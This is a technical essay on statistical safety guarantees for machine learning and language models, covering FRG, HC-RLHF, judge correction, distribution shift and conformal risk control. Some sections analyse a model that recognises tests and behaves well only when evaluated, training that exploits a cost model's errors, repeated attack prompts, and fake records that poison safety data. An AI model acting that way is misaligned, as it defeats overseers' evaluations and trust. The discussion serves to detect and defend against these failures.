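Luo and colleagues tested FRG, their algorithm for fair representations, on three datasets of personal records. Adult has about 41,000 records from the US census, Health has 55,000 patient records, and Income has 195,000 census records from California. The protected attribute was gender in the first two and marital status in the third. The network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each record into a short list of numbers that a second network uses to approximately reconstruct the record. The list had 50 numbers for Adult and Health and 100 for Income.

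The value of g is the largest gap in favourable predictions that any later model could produce from these numbers, minus a limit ε. FRG's fairness test uses its adversary to estimate that gap:

1. Train the adversary on the candidate data.
2. Pair people from the two groups in the safety data, and subtract the adversary's prediction for one from its prediction for the other. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of the gap, with a positive or negative sign.
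3. Compute a t interval for this average, with a failure probability of δ/2 on each side.
4. Take the end of the interval that is further from zero, ignore its sign, and subtract ε. If the result is at most zero, return the representation.

Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times per setting, with δ = 0.1, and set aside a tenth of the training records for the fairness test. They report that FRG stayed within the limit with a probability of at least 0.9 and returned a representation in at least 90% of runs. With 20 runs, a rate of 0.9 allows up to two violations.

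The six competing methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs on some task or predicted less accurately. Violations were more common when the limit was stricter and when the later task was to predict the protected attribute itself. One competitor, FARE, also has a statistical guarantee and kept to the limits. But its certified bounds were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted, and its representations tended to be less useful for prediction.

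### Is the adversary strong enough?

FRG's guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, meaning that no other model would produce a larger gap. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and approximate the optimal adversary by training a network to predict the group. If another model could produce a larger gap, the test underestimates g, and the t interval doesn't account for this error.

Training an adversary to predict gender accurately can fail to find the largest gap, even in a simple case. In the Adult data, about 67% of people belong to one gender and 33% to the other. Suppose the representation puts each person in category a or b, and category a contains 60% of the smaller group and 40% of the larger one. A model that approves everyone in category a therefore has a gap of 0.2. But the larger group is still the majority in both categories, at 57% of a and 75% of b, so the most accurate adversary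 always guesses the larger group and has a gap of zero. If it reports probabilities instead, its gap is about 0.036. Both gaps are below 0.04, the strictest limit in the main Adult experiment, although the true worst case is five times that limit.

The size of the fairness test for Adult suggests that FRG's adversary may have given nearly everyone the same answer. The test has about 2,460 records, of which about 820 belong to the smaller group, so there are at most 820 pairs if nobody appears twice. Suppose a representation contains no information about gender and the adversary names each gender half the time. The margin of error is then 0.041, so this perfectly fair representation would always fail a limit of 0.04. To pass in 90% of runs, the adversary would have to give at least 93% of people the same answer, or report probabilities that vary little. FRG returned a representation in at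 least 90% of runs, so either the adversary did one of these things or the software used the same people in several pairs, which would make the interval too narrow.

Weighting the two groups equally when training the adversary would correct this fault. Researchers can also check the adversary's AUC, which doesn't depend on group sizes. The AUC is the probability that the adversary gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. In the example it is 0.60, while a representation without information about gender would give 0.50.

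The reported failure rates have a similar limitation, because Luo and colleagues measured violations on only two or three tasks per collection. A representation can stay within the limit on all of those tasks and still allow a larger gap on another, so the true failure rate could be higher than the reported rate.

An earlier version of FRG did not use an adversary. In *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023) instead limited how much the representation reveals about the protected attribute, measured by the mutual information between them. A theorem converts this limit into a bound on the gap for every possible model, but the bound is very loose. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult, the mutual information had to stay below 0.0044. The representations then had gaps close to zero and predicted poorly.

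To make the method usable, Luo and colleagues relaxed the limit in 2023. For a gap limit of 0.08, they allowed a value of 0.32 on Adult, more than 70 times what the theorem required for the weaker gap limit of 0.2. They also tested the relaxed version on the UTKFace photos, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. The gap stayed below 0.08 in at least 90% of runs on both datasets, but they acknowledge that the relaxed version no longer has a formal guarantee. The 2025 version has a much tighter test, but its guarantee depends on the adversary.

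### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) uses separate reward and cost models, and maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero. HC-RLHF also uses separate reward and cost models, but adds a stricter training constraint and a held-out safety test. Chittepu and colleagues tried HC-RLHF on three small language models with about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B.

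The constraint is

g = average cost − τ ≤ 0

where τ is a threshold of zero or less. A lower threshold is stricter. The safety test should therefore subtract τ from every cost before it computes the upper bound. The published algorithm omits this step. It computes a t bound from the raw costs and returns the model if the bound is at most zero. The proof contains the same slip, because it treats the raw cost as an unbiased estimate of g, which is true only for τ = 0.

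The omission matters when τ is negative. Suppose τ is −12 and a model has an average cost of −5 with a standard deviation of 4. With 4,000 safety points and δ = 0.1, the bound on the average cost is about −4.9, so the published test would pass the model even though its average cost is 7 above τ. Candidate selection uses τ, so it probably wouldn't propose this model, but a guarantee can't depend on that. Subtracting τ in the test fixes this, and the mistake may exist only in the written algorithm.

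Chittepu and colleagues set τ = 0 and δ = 0.1 for their main test of the guarantee. They trained the smallest model 30 times on 1,000 data points, resampled for each trial, and measured the results on a large held-out data set. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none of the returned models broke the limit. Using held-out data is an advantage over the facial recognition experiment, because a model can't appear to meet the limit just by memorising its training prompts.

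But the margin in HC-RLHF's training made failure very unlikely. With the paper's batch sizes, candidate selection aims for an average cost between about 0.5 and 1 standard deviation below the limit, depending on whether a batch means the answers on one processor or on all four. A safety test with 4,000 points requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training target and behaves similarly on new prompts has an average cost about 30 standard errors below the limit, so it would pass almost any reasonable test. The 30 trials are therefore good evidence that candidate selection can find models well within this limit, but they provide almost no information about how often the test would pass an unsafe model.

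The limit may also have been easy to meet. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMA3.2-3B, using 72,000 training samples and one trial. The table shows whether each method's model met the limit on held-out data.

| Threshold τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

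Safe RLHF met the zero threshold by a wide margin without any safety test. If the same was true of the smaller model, it would also have had no failures in 30 trials at τ = 0. The experiment would have been more informative at a threshold that Safe RLHF sometimes misses.

With one trial, the table can't show how often either method fails. A single Safe RLHF model with an average cost of −8 would produce the whole first row, and a single HC-RLHF model with an average cost of −13 would produce the second. HC-RLHF reached a lower average cost, as expected from its larger training margin. The cost values have no fixed meaning, because the cost model was trained only on comparisons between answers, which don't determine what score separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

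HC-RLHF's safety gains did not make its answers less helpful. When the cost model classified both methods' answers as harmless, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model classified between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as harmless. Training had also used both scoring models, so a separate judge is a better check.

GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, compared the answers of the two LLaMA3.2-3B models on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, with 15 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 prompts and less harmless on 29, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, a difference at least this large would occur in about 6% of samples. The independent evidence is therefore fairly strong for helpfulness and weaker for harmlessness.

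### How many trainings would confirm the failure rate?

The failure probability δ describes runs of the whole algorithm, so each training run provides one data point, however many photos or prompts it uses. After n independent runs without a failure, the exact binomial bound used earlier for rare harms gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. The facial recognition experiment is therefore consistent with the promised 5%, but also with a failure rate of 7%. The table gives this bound for all three experiments.

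| Experiment | Promised failure rate | Runs | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failure-free runs needed to confirm the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face network | 5% | 40 per data size | 0 | 7.2% | 59 |
| FRG | 10% | 20 per setting | 0 to 2 | 13.9% to 28.3% | 29 |
| HC-RLHF | 10% | 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 29 |

Only HC-RLHF's experiment has enough runs, and it has barely enough. Its result applies only to one small model, one data size and one threshold. It would not confirm a failure rate of 5%, a common choice for δ.

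Pooling runs from different data sizes would produce a smaller number, but that number would be an average over those sizes. It would also include the three smallest sizes, where the face network had no failures only because the algorithm always returned NSF.

The 59 runs are enough only if none of them fails. With one failure, confirming a rate of 5% takes 93 runs, and with two it takes 124. Even an algorithm that is much safer than promised, with a true failure rate of 1%, has about a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 runs. Confirming a promised rate of 1% takes at least 299 runs.

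Small models make these repeated runs practical. By the earlier estimate, one HC-RLHF run on a model with 3 billion parameters takes about four hours on one processor under ideal conditions, so 59 runs would take about ten days. Training the same model from scratch 59 times would take more than 300 years of processor time. Independent runs also need independent data, so 59 runs at 72,000 prompts each would use about 4.2 million prompts. Resampling one data set takes fewer prompts, but it measures how often the algorithm fails when that data set is the whole population.

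A researcher can check the confidence bound alone without repeating the training. They can take one finished network, choose a limit slightly below its true violation rate, and save its scores on a large collection of labelled examples. Drawing 10,000 safety sets from those scores and repeating the test on each takes seconds. If δ is 0.05, the network should pass at most about 500 of the 10,000 tests. Giguere's experiment with 1,000 samples of criminal records checked fairness bounds in a similar way.

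This check would reveal a poor normal approximation, and running the real software would also expose errors such as a missing τ. The check would not detect safety prompts that leaked into training, or an adversary that is too weak. Repeated full runs can detect those problems if researchers measure the returned models on fresh data with a better adversary. The proof remains the main reason to believe the failure rate, and experiments are most useful for finding where the software or data don't meet the proof's assumptions.

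### Other work from 2025 and 2026

Several newer projects address parts of the same problem for language models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, proposes a fixed penalty to enforce the kind of limit used in Safe RLHF. The penalty affects which model training finds, but a Seldonian guarantee would still require a valid bound on the finished model, such as one from a held-out test.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact binomial bound to a single prompt. Sampling many answers to that prompt gives confidence limits on the probability that an answer is harmful, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. But if harmful answers are extremely rare, ordinary sampling will probably find none, and the lower limit is then zero.

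Nazeri and colleagues' algorithm therefore searches for harmful answers more efficiently. A language model builds its answer one token at a time, so the possible answers form a branching tree. The algorithm uses the network's internal features to explore the branches most likely to lead to harm. They report useful lower bounds on the probability of harm for state-of-the-art models, even when that probability is very small.

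A lower bound above the permitted rate for some prompt can show that a model is unsafe, which gives a developer good reason to withhold it. A low bound does not show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed the harmful branches. The bound also applies to one chosen prompt, whereas a Seldonian safety test covers the average over a population of prompts.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) questions whether the average is the right quantity to limit. It studies fine-tuning that makes a model worse on safety examples, and measures how much the loss on each example rises relative to the original model. Suppose an increase of 0.1 on any one example would be unacceptable. A limit of 0.01 on the average increase would still allow increases of 0.1 on up to 10% of the examples if the loss on the rest didn't change. The paper therefore requires the increase to stay below a threshold on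 most examples.

HC-RLHF's constraint has the same weakness. If 10% of a model's answers had a cost of 20 and the rest −5, the average would be −2.5, and the model would easily pass at τ = 0. Limiting the share of answers whose cost exceeds a threshold, as suggested earlier for unbounded scores, would rule out such a model and allow an exact binomial test.

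## What does a passed test say about harm in deployment?

A passed test supports only the claim that the average of the chosen measurement is probably within its limit for inputs like those in the safety data. A model can pass and still do a lot of harm, because the measurement may not track harm, real users may send prompts unlike those in the test, and the average can be within its limit even when a few answers are terrible.

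### Does a cost below zero mean harmless?

HC-RLHF, the algorithm by Chittepu and colleagues, tests whether a language model's average cost is below a threshold. Its cost model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the more harmful answer. Training minimises the average of

−log σ( C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the more harmful answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability.

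Now take any function h of the prompt and add it to every score:

C′(x, y) = C(x, y) + h(x)

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so h(x) cancels and the loss stays the same. No amount of comparison data can therefore show whether C or C′ is the better cost model, but the choice can decide whether a language model passes the safety test. A language model with an average cost of −5 passes at a threshold of zero. Adding 10 to every score raises its average to +5, and it fails. The statistical guarantee is valid for either cost model, but a cost of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. The share of HC-RLHF's answers that its cost model classified as harmless has the same problem, because that classification also uses zero as the boundary.

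The starting weights and the training data determine where zero falls on the score scale, and neither contains a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. This is true even though training doesn't choose the offset at random, and scores may be fairly stable from one training run to the next. Adding the same constant to all scores doesn't change the loss, so a constant in the network's last layer stays at its starting value unless a penalty on large weights pulls it towards zero.

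A better reply is that average costs can still be used to compare language models. If two models answer the same prompts, h(x) adds the same amount to both averages, so the difference between them doesn't change. A developer could therefore require the new model's average cost to be at least 2 below the old model's. For a single prompt, a difference of 2 means people would mark the old model's answer as more harmful about 88% of the time. The insulin experiment used a relative limit of this kind, with the doctor's settings as the baseline. Such a limit makes sense if the old model is already acceptable.

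Labels can also give zero a meaning. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to label each answer as safe or unsafe, and added a term to the loss for each answer:

−log σ( s × C(x, y) )

Here s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The term pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so adding h(x) to every score now changes the loss. Chittepu and colleagues removed these terms because they considered them an artificial way of widening the gap between scores, but no other part of the loss fixed the position of zero.

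Restoring the terms would help, but it wouldn't make the cost model accurate. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds of their experiment put 86% of test answers on the correct side of zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues, using an example with five answers, that the terms are too weak because k answers to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the comparisons may push a harmless answer above zero just because the others are even safer. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison comes with the labels of both its answers, so the comparisons don't outnumber the labels. The comparisons and labels also needn't conflict. For example, scores of −10, −20, −30, −40 and −50 satisfy all ten comparisons among five harmless answers, and all five labels. A harmless answer should end up above zero only if the labels contradict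 one another or something prevents the network from fitting the data, such as too little training.

The paper's evidence about keywords is more worrying. The Safe RLHF cost model gave a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, to an answer that told a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The paper's own classifier, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave the same answer 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. However, Dai and colleagues found that training with a safety classifier's scores as the cost made the language model's answers much less harmless than training with their combined cost model. A developer can use both models, since comparisons between answers give a more useful signal for training, while the safety test requires only a judgment of whether each answer is harmful.

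### Can human labels correct an automated judge?

People can check a sample of the judge's decisions and use the disagreements to correct its average. This is the idea of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. The judge scores a large number N of answers, and people also label a random sample of n answers from the same model. Write f for the judge's score and Y for the human label, both 0 or 1. The estimated violation rate is

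average of f over the N answers + average of (Y − f) over the n answers

The second average corrects the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, because its few disagreements with people vary less than the labels do.

Suppose that 8% of a model's answers are harmful. The judge misses a quarter of these, or 2% of all answers, and wrongly flags another 1%. It therefore reports a rate of 7%, and the correction adds the missing percentage point. With 100,000 judged answers and 1,000 human labels, the 95% upper bound is typically about 8.9%, compared with 9.4% from the human labels alone. With the judge's help, people could get 9.4% by labeling only about 410 answers, which would save about ten hours at one minute per answer.

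The saving depends on how accurate the judge is. If the judge were wrong about 14% of these answers, it would disagree with people more often than the model does harm, and the corrected estimate would be less precise than one made without the judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss of precision by giving a poor judge less weight.

These bounds use the normal approximation, so a test based on them is quasi-Seldonian. An empirical Bernstein bound on the disagreements would avoid the approximation, but with 1,000 labels it gives about 11.2%, no better than the same bound without a judge. Even with a judge, the test needs large samples when harm is rare. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for harmful answers that the judge misses still takes about 3,000 human labels with no misses.

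Epidemiologists have a related method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. If the judge flags a share q of all answers, a share a of the harmful ones and a share b of the harmless ones, the true violation rate is

(q − b) / (a − b)

People can estimate a and b from labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) draw on this method and on prediction-powered inference. Training can change a and b, so estimates made for one model may be wrong for a new one.

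For example, suppose half of a language model's answers are harmful, and the cost model misses 10% of the harmful ones and never flags a harmless one. Training then teaches the language model to give only answers that the cost model accepts, in their original proportions. Of every 55 accepted answers, 5 are harmful, so the true rate is about 9%. But a safety test that uses the same cost model finds no violations, and with 4,000 prompts it puts the rate below 0.1%. The cost model now misses every harmful answer the language model gives, up from 10% before training. The true rate is even higher if the harmful answers it misses are also more helpful, because training then favours them.

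Training against a cost model can still reduce real harm. In Safe RLHF, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled as harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new cost model in each of three rounds, which made it harder for the language model to keep exploiting the same errors in the cost model. A developer who runs only one round has less protection, and should at least have people label a random sample of the final model's answers. A second judge that wasn't used in training also helps, unless it makes the same mistakes as the cost model.

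*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) computes an interval for each answer, meant to contain the correct score 90% of the time. Wide intervals show which answers a person should check, but the intervals don't correct the judge's average score.

Human labels have errors too. Safe RLHF reports only 66.5% agreement among its crowdworkers on safety. A test based on their labels certifies how often such people would call an answer harmful, which might differ from how often specialists would.

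### What if the users change?

Suppose a safety set contains 900 prompts from adults and 100 from teenagers. The model breaks the rule on 4% of the adults' prompts and 20% of the teenagers', so the overall rate is 5.6%. The t bound is 6.8%, so the model passes a test with a 10% limit. If teenagers later make up 40% of users, the rate rises to 10.4%, although the model hasn't changed.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the Seldonian guarantee to changes of this kind. The user has to supply the groups' new proportions, or a range for each. The algorithm reweights the safety data to match, using the worst case within any ranges. If teenagers could make up as much as 25% of users, the upper bound in the example is 9.8%, and the model passes. If they could make up 30%, the bound is 10.9% and the algorithm returns NSF, even though the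 observed rates imply a rate of only 8.8%. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from having just 100 teenagers in the safety set.

The guarantee also assumes that behaviour within each group stays the same. Chittepu and colleagues describe two ways prompts can change after training. Harmful requests may become more common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Reweighting can deal with the first change if the safety data include the type of each request, but not with the second, because the new phrasings aren't in the data.

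Without a list of groups, the user can limit the size of the shift. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and real use give to any set of prompts. This is called the total variation distance. For 0-or-1 scores and a fixed model,

violation rate in use ≤ violation rate in the test + d

If d is 0.05, a test bound of 9.4% becomes a bound of 14.4% in deployment. To guarantee 10% in deployment, the test bound would have to be 5%. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives similar limits for differences between groups, whatever caused the shift. Its example is a classifier trained on US census-style data from 2014, which could become less accurate and less fair when used on data from 2018. d is hard to know before deployment because the developer has no data from the future.

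### Attackers and corrupted records

An attacker can look for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, then send it repeatedly. If that prompt makes up one in a million ordinary queries, it barely affects the test, but it can make up all of the attacker's queries. The distance d is then close to 1 and the bound is useless. Adding known attacks to the safety data certifies the model only against attacks drawn from the same source. A developer can do better by running an automated attack program against the finished model and counting how often it succeeds. The resulting bound applies only to that program and that number of attempts, and a stronger attacker may succeed more often.

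Someone can also corrupt the safety data. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied this for tests that use importance sampling on logged records. In a small navigation problem and in simulated diabetes treatment, they added fake records to 1,500 real ones and checked whether a policy worse than the old one would pass.

With ordinary importance sampling, 49 fakes were enough in both problems. The probability of passing went from about 0% to about 100%. The best fake combines a perfect outcome with the largest possible weight, w. Among m records in total, k such fakes add w × k/m to the estimate, while Hoeffding's inequality subtracts a margin of

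w × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For m = 1,549 and δ = 0.05, the two are equal at k ≈ 48.2. The weight w appears in both, so its size barely matters. This explains why the two problems needed the same number of fakes.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights to reduce noise. A single false record was enough to distort its estimate, because that record's enormous weight dominates the sum and makes the estimate almost equal to the record's perfect outcome. The corruption needn't be deliberate. Ozisik and Thomas point out that a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce 49 false records in one morning.

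The paper's remedy, Panacea, clips the weights. At its strictest setting, it raised the number of fake records needed from 1 to 65 in the diabetes problem with the variant. The user has to know an upper limit on the number of corrupt records, and stronger clipping makes it harder for good policies to pass.

Ordinary held-out tests are much less fragile because every record has a weight of 1. Suppose up to 10 of 1,000 records might be wrongly labeled "harmless". The exact binomial test for a 10% limit normally allows 84 violations, so the developer can keep the guarantee by allowing only 74. This adjustment also requires a trustworthy upper bound on the number of labeling errors.

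### What if the model recognises the test?

A language model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave well in the test and badly in deployment. More test prompts wouldn't reveal this, since the model would behave well on those too.

If a model can recognise a test, the sampling assumption has failed. If test prompts came from the same source as real ones and reached the model in exactly the same way, no model could tell them apart. A model that can must be using some difference, such as unusually neat wording, invented company names or missing conversation history.

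This gives the developer a way to look for trouble. They can train a classifier on equal numbers of test and real prompts, including everything else the model sees, and measure how often it guesses correctly on new ones. If the best possible classifier has accuracy A, then

d = 2A − 1

A classifier accuracy of 55% gives d = 0.10, so a 9.4% bound from the test becomes a 19.4% bound in deployment. This is the worst case, in which the model's misbehavior depends on every available clue that separates deployment from testing. An accuracy near 50% is reassuring but doesn't prove that d is small, because the classifier may miss clues that affect the model's behavior, a weakness FRG's adversary shares.

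Using recent real queries as test prompts removes many of the clues. Removing them is harder when the model acts on files, websites or other people's computers, because the developer would need a convincing copy of those surroundings in which mistakes do no damage.

### Averages and the worst answers

Dai and colleagues first required that no answer have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. A low average can still include harmful answers, as in the earlier example with costs of 20 and −5, and the harm can be much rarer and more severe than in that example.

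Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000, and every other answer has a cost of −5. The average cost is about −4.0. A safety test with 4,000 prompts would produce about four of the harmful answers, and with δ = 0.1 the t-based upper bound on the average cost would typically be about −3.4. The model would pass at a threshold of zero even though the harmful answers appeared in the test.

A tail constraint instead limits the cost of the worst answers. One common choice is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share β of answers. In the example, the worst 1% consists of 0.1% of answers with a cost of 1,000 and 0.9% with a cost of −5, so its average is 95.5 and the model clearly fails.

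To test such a limit, one can write the CVaR as an ordinary average:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all t, of t + average of max(0, C − t) / β

Any fixed t gives a number at least as large as the CVaR, so the developer can choose t using the candidate data and apply a standard bound to the safety data. But dividing by β makes the margin much wider. The table shows how many answers are needed for a margin of 0.1 when costs are between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05. For the CVaR, the empirical Bernstein column assumes the largest variance possible when a share β of the costs exceeds t, and for the ordinary average it assumes the largest possible variance of the costs.

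| Quantity to limit | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all answers | 150 | 330 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 15,000 | 8,300 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1.5 million | 90,000 |

Harm scores without an upper limit need a cap, as before. It is simpler to define several levels of severity and apply the exact binomial test to the share of answers at each level, using a separate δ for each level. Tests for the most severe levels still need very large samples.

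A tail constraint also needs a cost model whose scores are comparable across prompts. If the scores include an offset h(x) that depends only on the prompt x, it cancels when a developer compares two models' average costs on the same prompts, but it can change which answers count as the worst 1%. Human severity ratings would avoid this problem, but 90,000 ratings at one minute each would take 1,500 hours.

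## Can a layer around the network be certified instead of its weights?

A developer can certify a layer around a trained network by leaving the weights unchanged and using held-out data to choose a few settings, such as how risky an answer must look before the system refuses to show it. The certificate then covers the network and its filter as one system. If one setting fails, another may pass without retraining. People need to judge the network's answers only once, because the filter changes which answers users see but not the answers themselves.

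### Testing a grid of settings

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for choosing such settings. The user picks a limit α on the risk R, which is the average of some loss, and the returned setting must meet the Seldonian requirement with g = R − α. The held-out data that decide the setting are known as calibration data, and the steps are:

1. List N settings before looking at the calibration data.
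2. For each setting, compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the risk were exactly α.
3. Correct for having tested N settings. The Bonferroni correction, a form of the union bound, accepts a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N.
4. Choose any accepted setting. If there is none, return nothing.

If k of m answers are harmful, the p-value is Pr(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k). It is at most δ if and only if the exact binomial bound is at most α, so each test is the familiar safety test. In step 4, the developer may reuse the calibration data to choose the most useful accepted setting. The correction ensures that all accepted settings are safe at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so this reuse is not leakage.

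### An example with a refusal threshold

Suppose people judge a language model's answers to 1,000 calibration prompts and find 120 harmful. With a limit of 10% and δ of 0.05, the model alone would fail. A separate model rates the risk of each answer from 0 to 1, and the system refuses to show answers that score above a threshold. A refusal counts as harmless.

| Refuse above | Refusals | Harmful answers shown | p-value | Bonferroni (0.01) | Fixed order (0.05) |
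|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 35 | Below 0.0001 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.4 | 220 | 55 | Below 0.0001 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.6 | 120 | 70 | 0.0006 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.8 | 50 | 82 | 0.030 | Fail | Pass |
| Never refuse | 0 | 120 | 0.98 | Fail | Fail |

With the Bonferroni correction, 0.6 is the loosest threshold that passes. It withholds 50 harmful answers, but also 70 harmless ones.

The last column uses fixed sequence testing, which starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order. That happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of accepting any unsafe threshold is also at most δ. This bound doesn't hold for a developer who keeps retraining and testing at the full δ until a model passes, because each failure leads to another chance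 to pass by luck. In the example, fixed sequence testing allows a threshold of 0.8, which withholds only 12 harmless answers.

Skipping the correction weakens the guarantee when no such argument applies. *IntroConformal* (2026), which removes doubtful claims from the answers of models that process images and text, tests each threshold separately at a limit of 10%, so the guarantee that covers all the thresholds together has a limit of up to 17%.

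The standard Seldonian split would have wasted data here. With 500 prompts for choosing the threshold and 500 for testing it, there would be about 41 harmful answers in the test at the 0.8 threshold. The p-value would be about 0.10, so the threshold would fail.

The grid can be very large if neighbouring settings behave similarly. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested about a million pairs of thresholds for an image classifier on 8,000 calibration images. One threshold controlled when to reject an image as unfamiliar, and the other how many possible labels to return. They used a method that passes the δ of each accepted setting on to its neighbours. With δ = 0.1, the chosen pair broke the limits in 10% of random data splits, as the theory allows.

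The setting can also be a prompt rather than a number. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes to certify a guardrail by optimising its system prompt, the instructions that specify what a general-purpose language model should block, while leaving the weights unchanged. Prompts have no natural order from strict to loose, so fixed sequence testing would need an order chosen with separate data.

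### A guarantee that holds on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that lets more answers through. If each loss is at most B, their method picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the m calibration losses + B) / (m + 1) ≤ α

In the example, B is 1, so a threshold can pass with up to 99 harmful answers in 1,000, compared with 84 under the exact binomial test.

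We can see why this works by supposing that we also know the loss on the next prompt. We could then choose a threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,001 prompts at or below 10%. If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss is at most 10%. In practice we don't know that loss, so the method uses the worst possible value, which makes the threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold never lets through more harmful answers, so the expected loss stays within the limit.

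*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation is over both the calibration data and the new data point. The threshold from a single calibration can therefore give an average loss above the limit. In an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a network marked growths in images of the gut, and the limit on the average share of growth pixels it missed was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If these rates were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of the spread is noise from the small test sets.

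Neither guarantee implies the other at the same limit. A Seldonian test with a 10% limit and δ = 0.05 allows an average rate of up to 14.5%, because every answer could be harmful in the 5% of calibrations that exceed the limit. Keeping the average at or below 0.5% does ensure that no more than 5% of calibrations give a rate above 10%, but conformal risk control would then allow only 4 harmful answers in 1,000, compared with 84 under the Seldonian test. The high-probability guarantee better suits a company that calibrates one filter for millions of users, because it relies on a single calibration. The average is more relevant to someone responsible for thousands of separately calibrated systems.

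Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss. A stricter filter can violate this condition if most of the answers it removes are harmless, because the harmful share of the answers shown can then rise. Without the condition, the expected loss can be almost as high as B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the chosen setting to be stable when the data change slightly, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires a calibration set that is large relative to the grid. Fixed sequence testing doesn't need the condition. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses fixed sequence testing to scan 200 thresholds for showing a language model's output.

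What a risk limit guarantees also depends on which actions the risk is averaged over. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. The agent carries out an action only if the action's risk score is at or below a threshold, and the loss is 1 if it carries out a harmful action. The formula averages this loss over all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the limit is 1% and the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposals, up to 10% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. *CORA*, however, interprets the 1% limit to mean that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

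### Sampling and filtering answers

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) combines both kinds of guarantee in a system that answers factual questions with a set of candidate answers. The first stage chooses how many answers to sample from the language model. For each number up to a maximum, it computes the exact binomial bound on the share of questions for which no sampled answer is correct, then takes the smallest number whose bound is within the limit. If no number qualifies, the system abstains. This stage doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because extra samples can't remove a correct answer. The second stage uses conformal risk control to choose a filter that discards uncertain answers.

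Limits of 5% for the first stage and 10% for the second give a combined limit of 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5%. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had average miss rates between 12.5% and 13.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. An earlier method, TRON, relied on the assumption that enough sampling always produces a correct answer. With a first-stage limit of 3%, it missed on more than 6% of the test questions for one model, while SAFER stayed within every limit tested.

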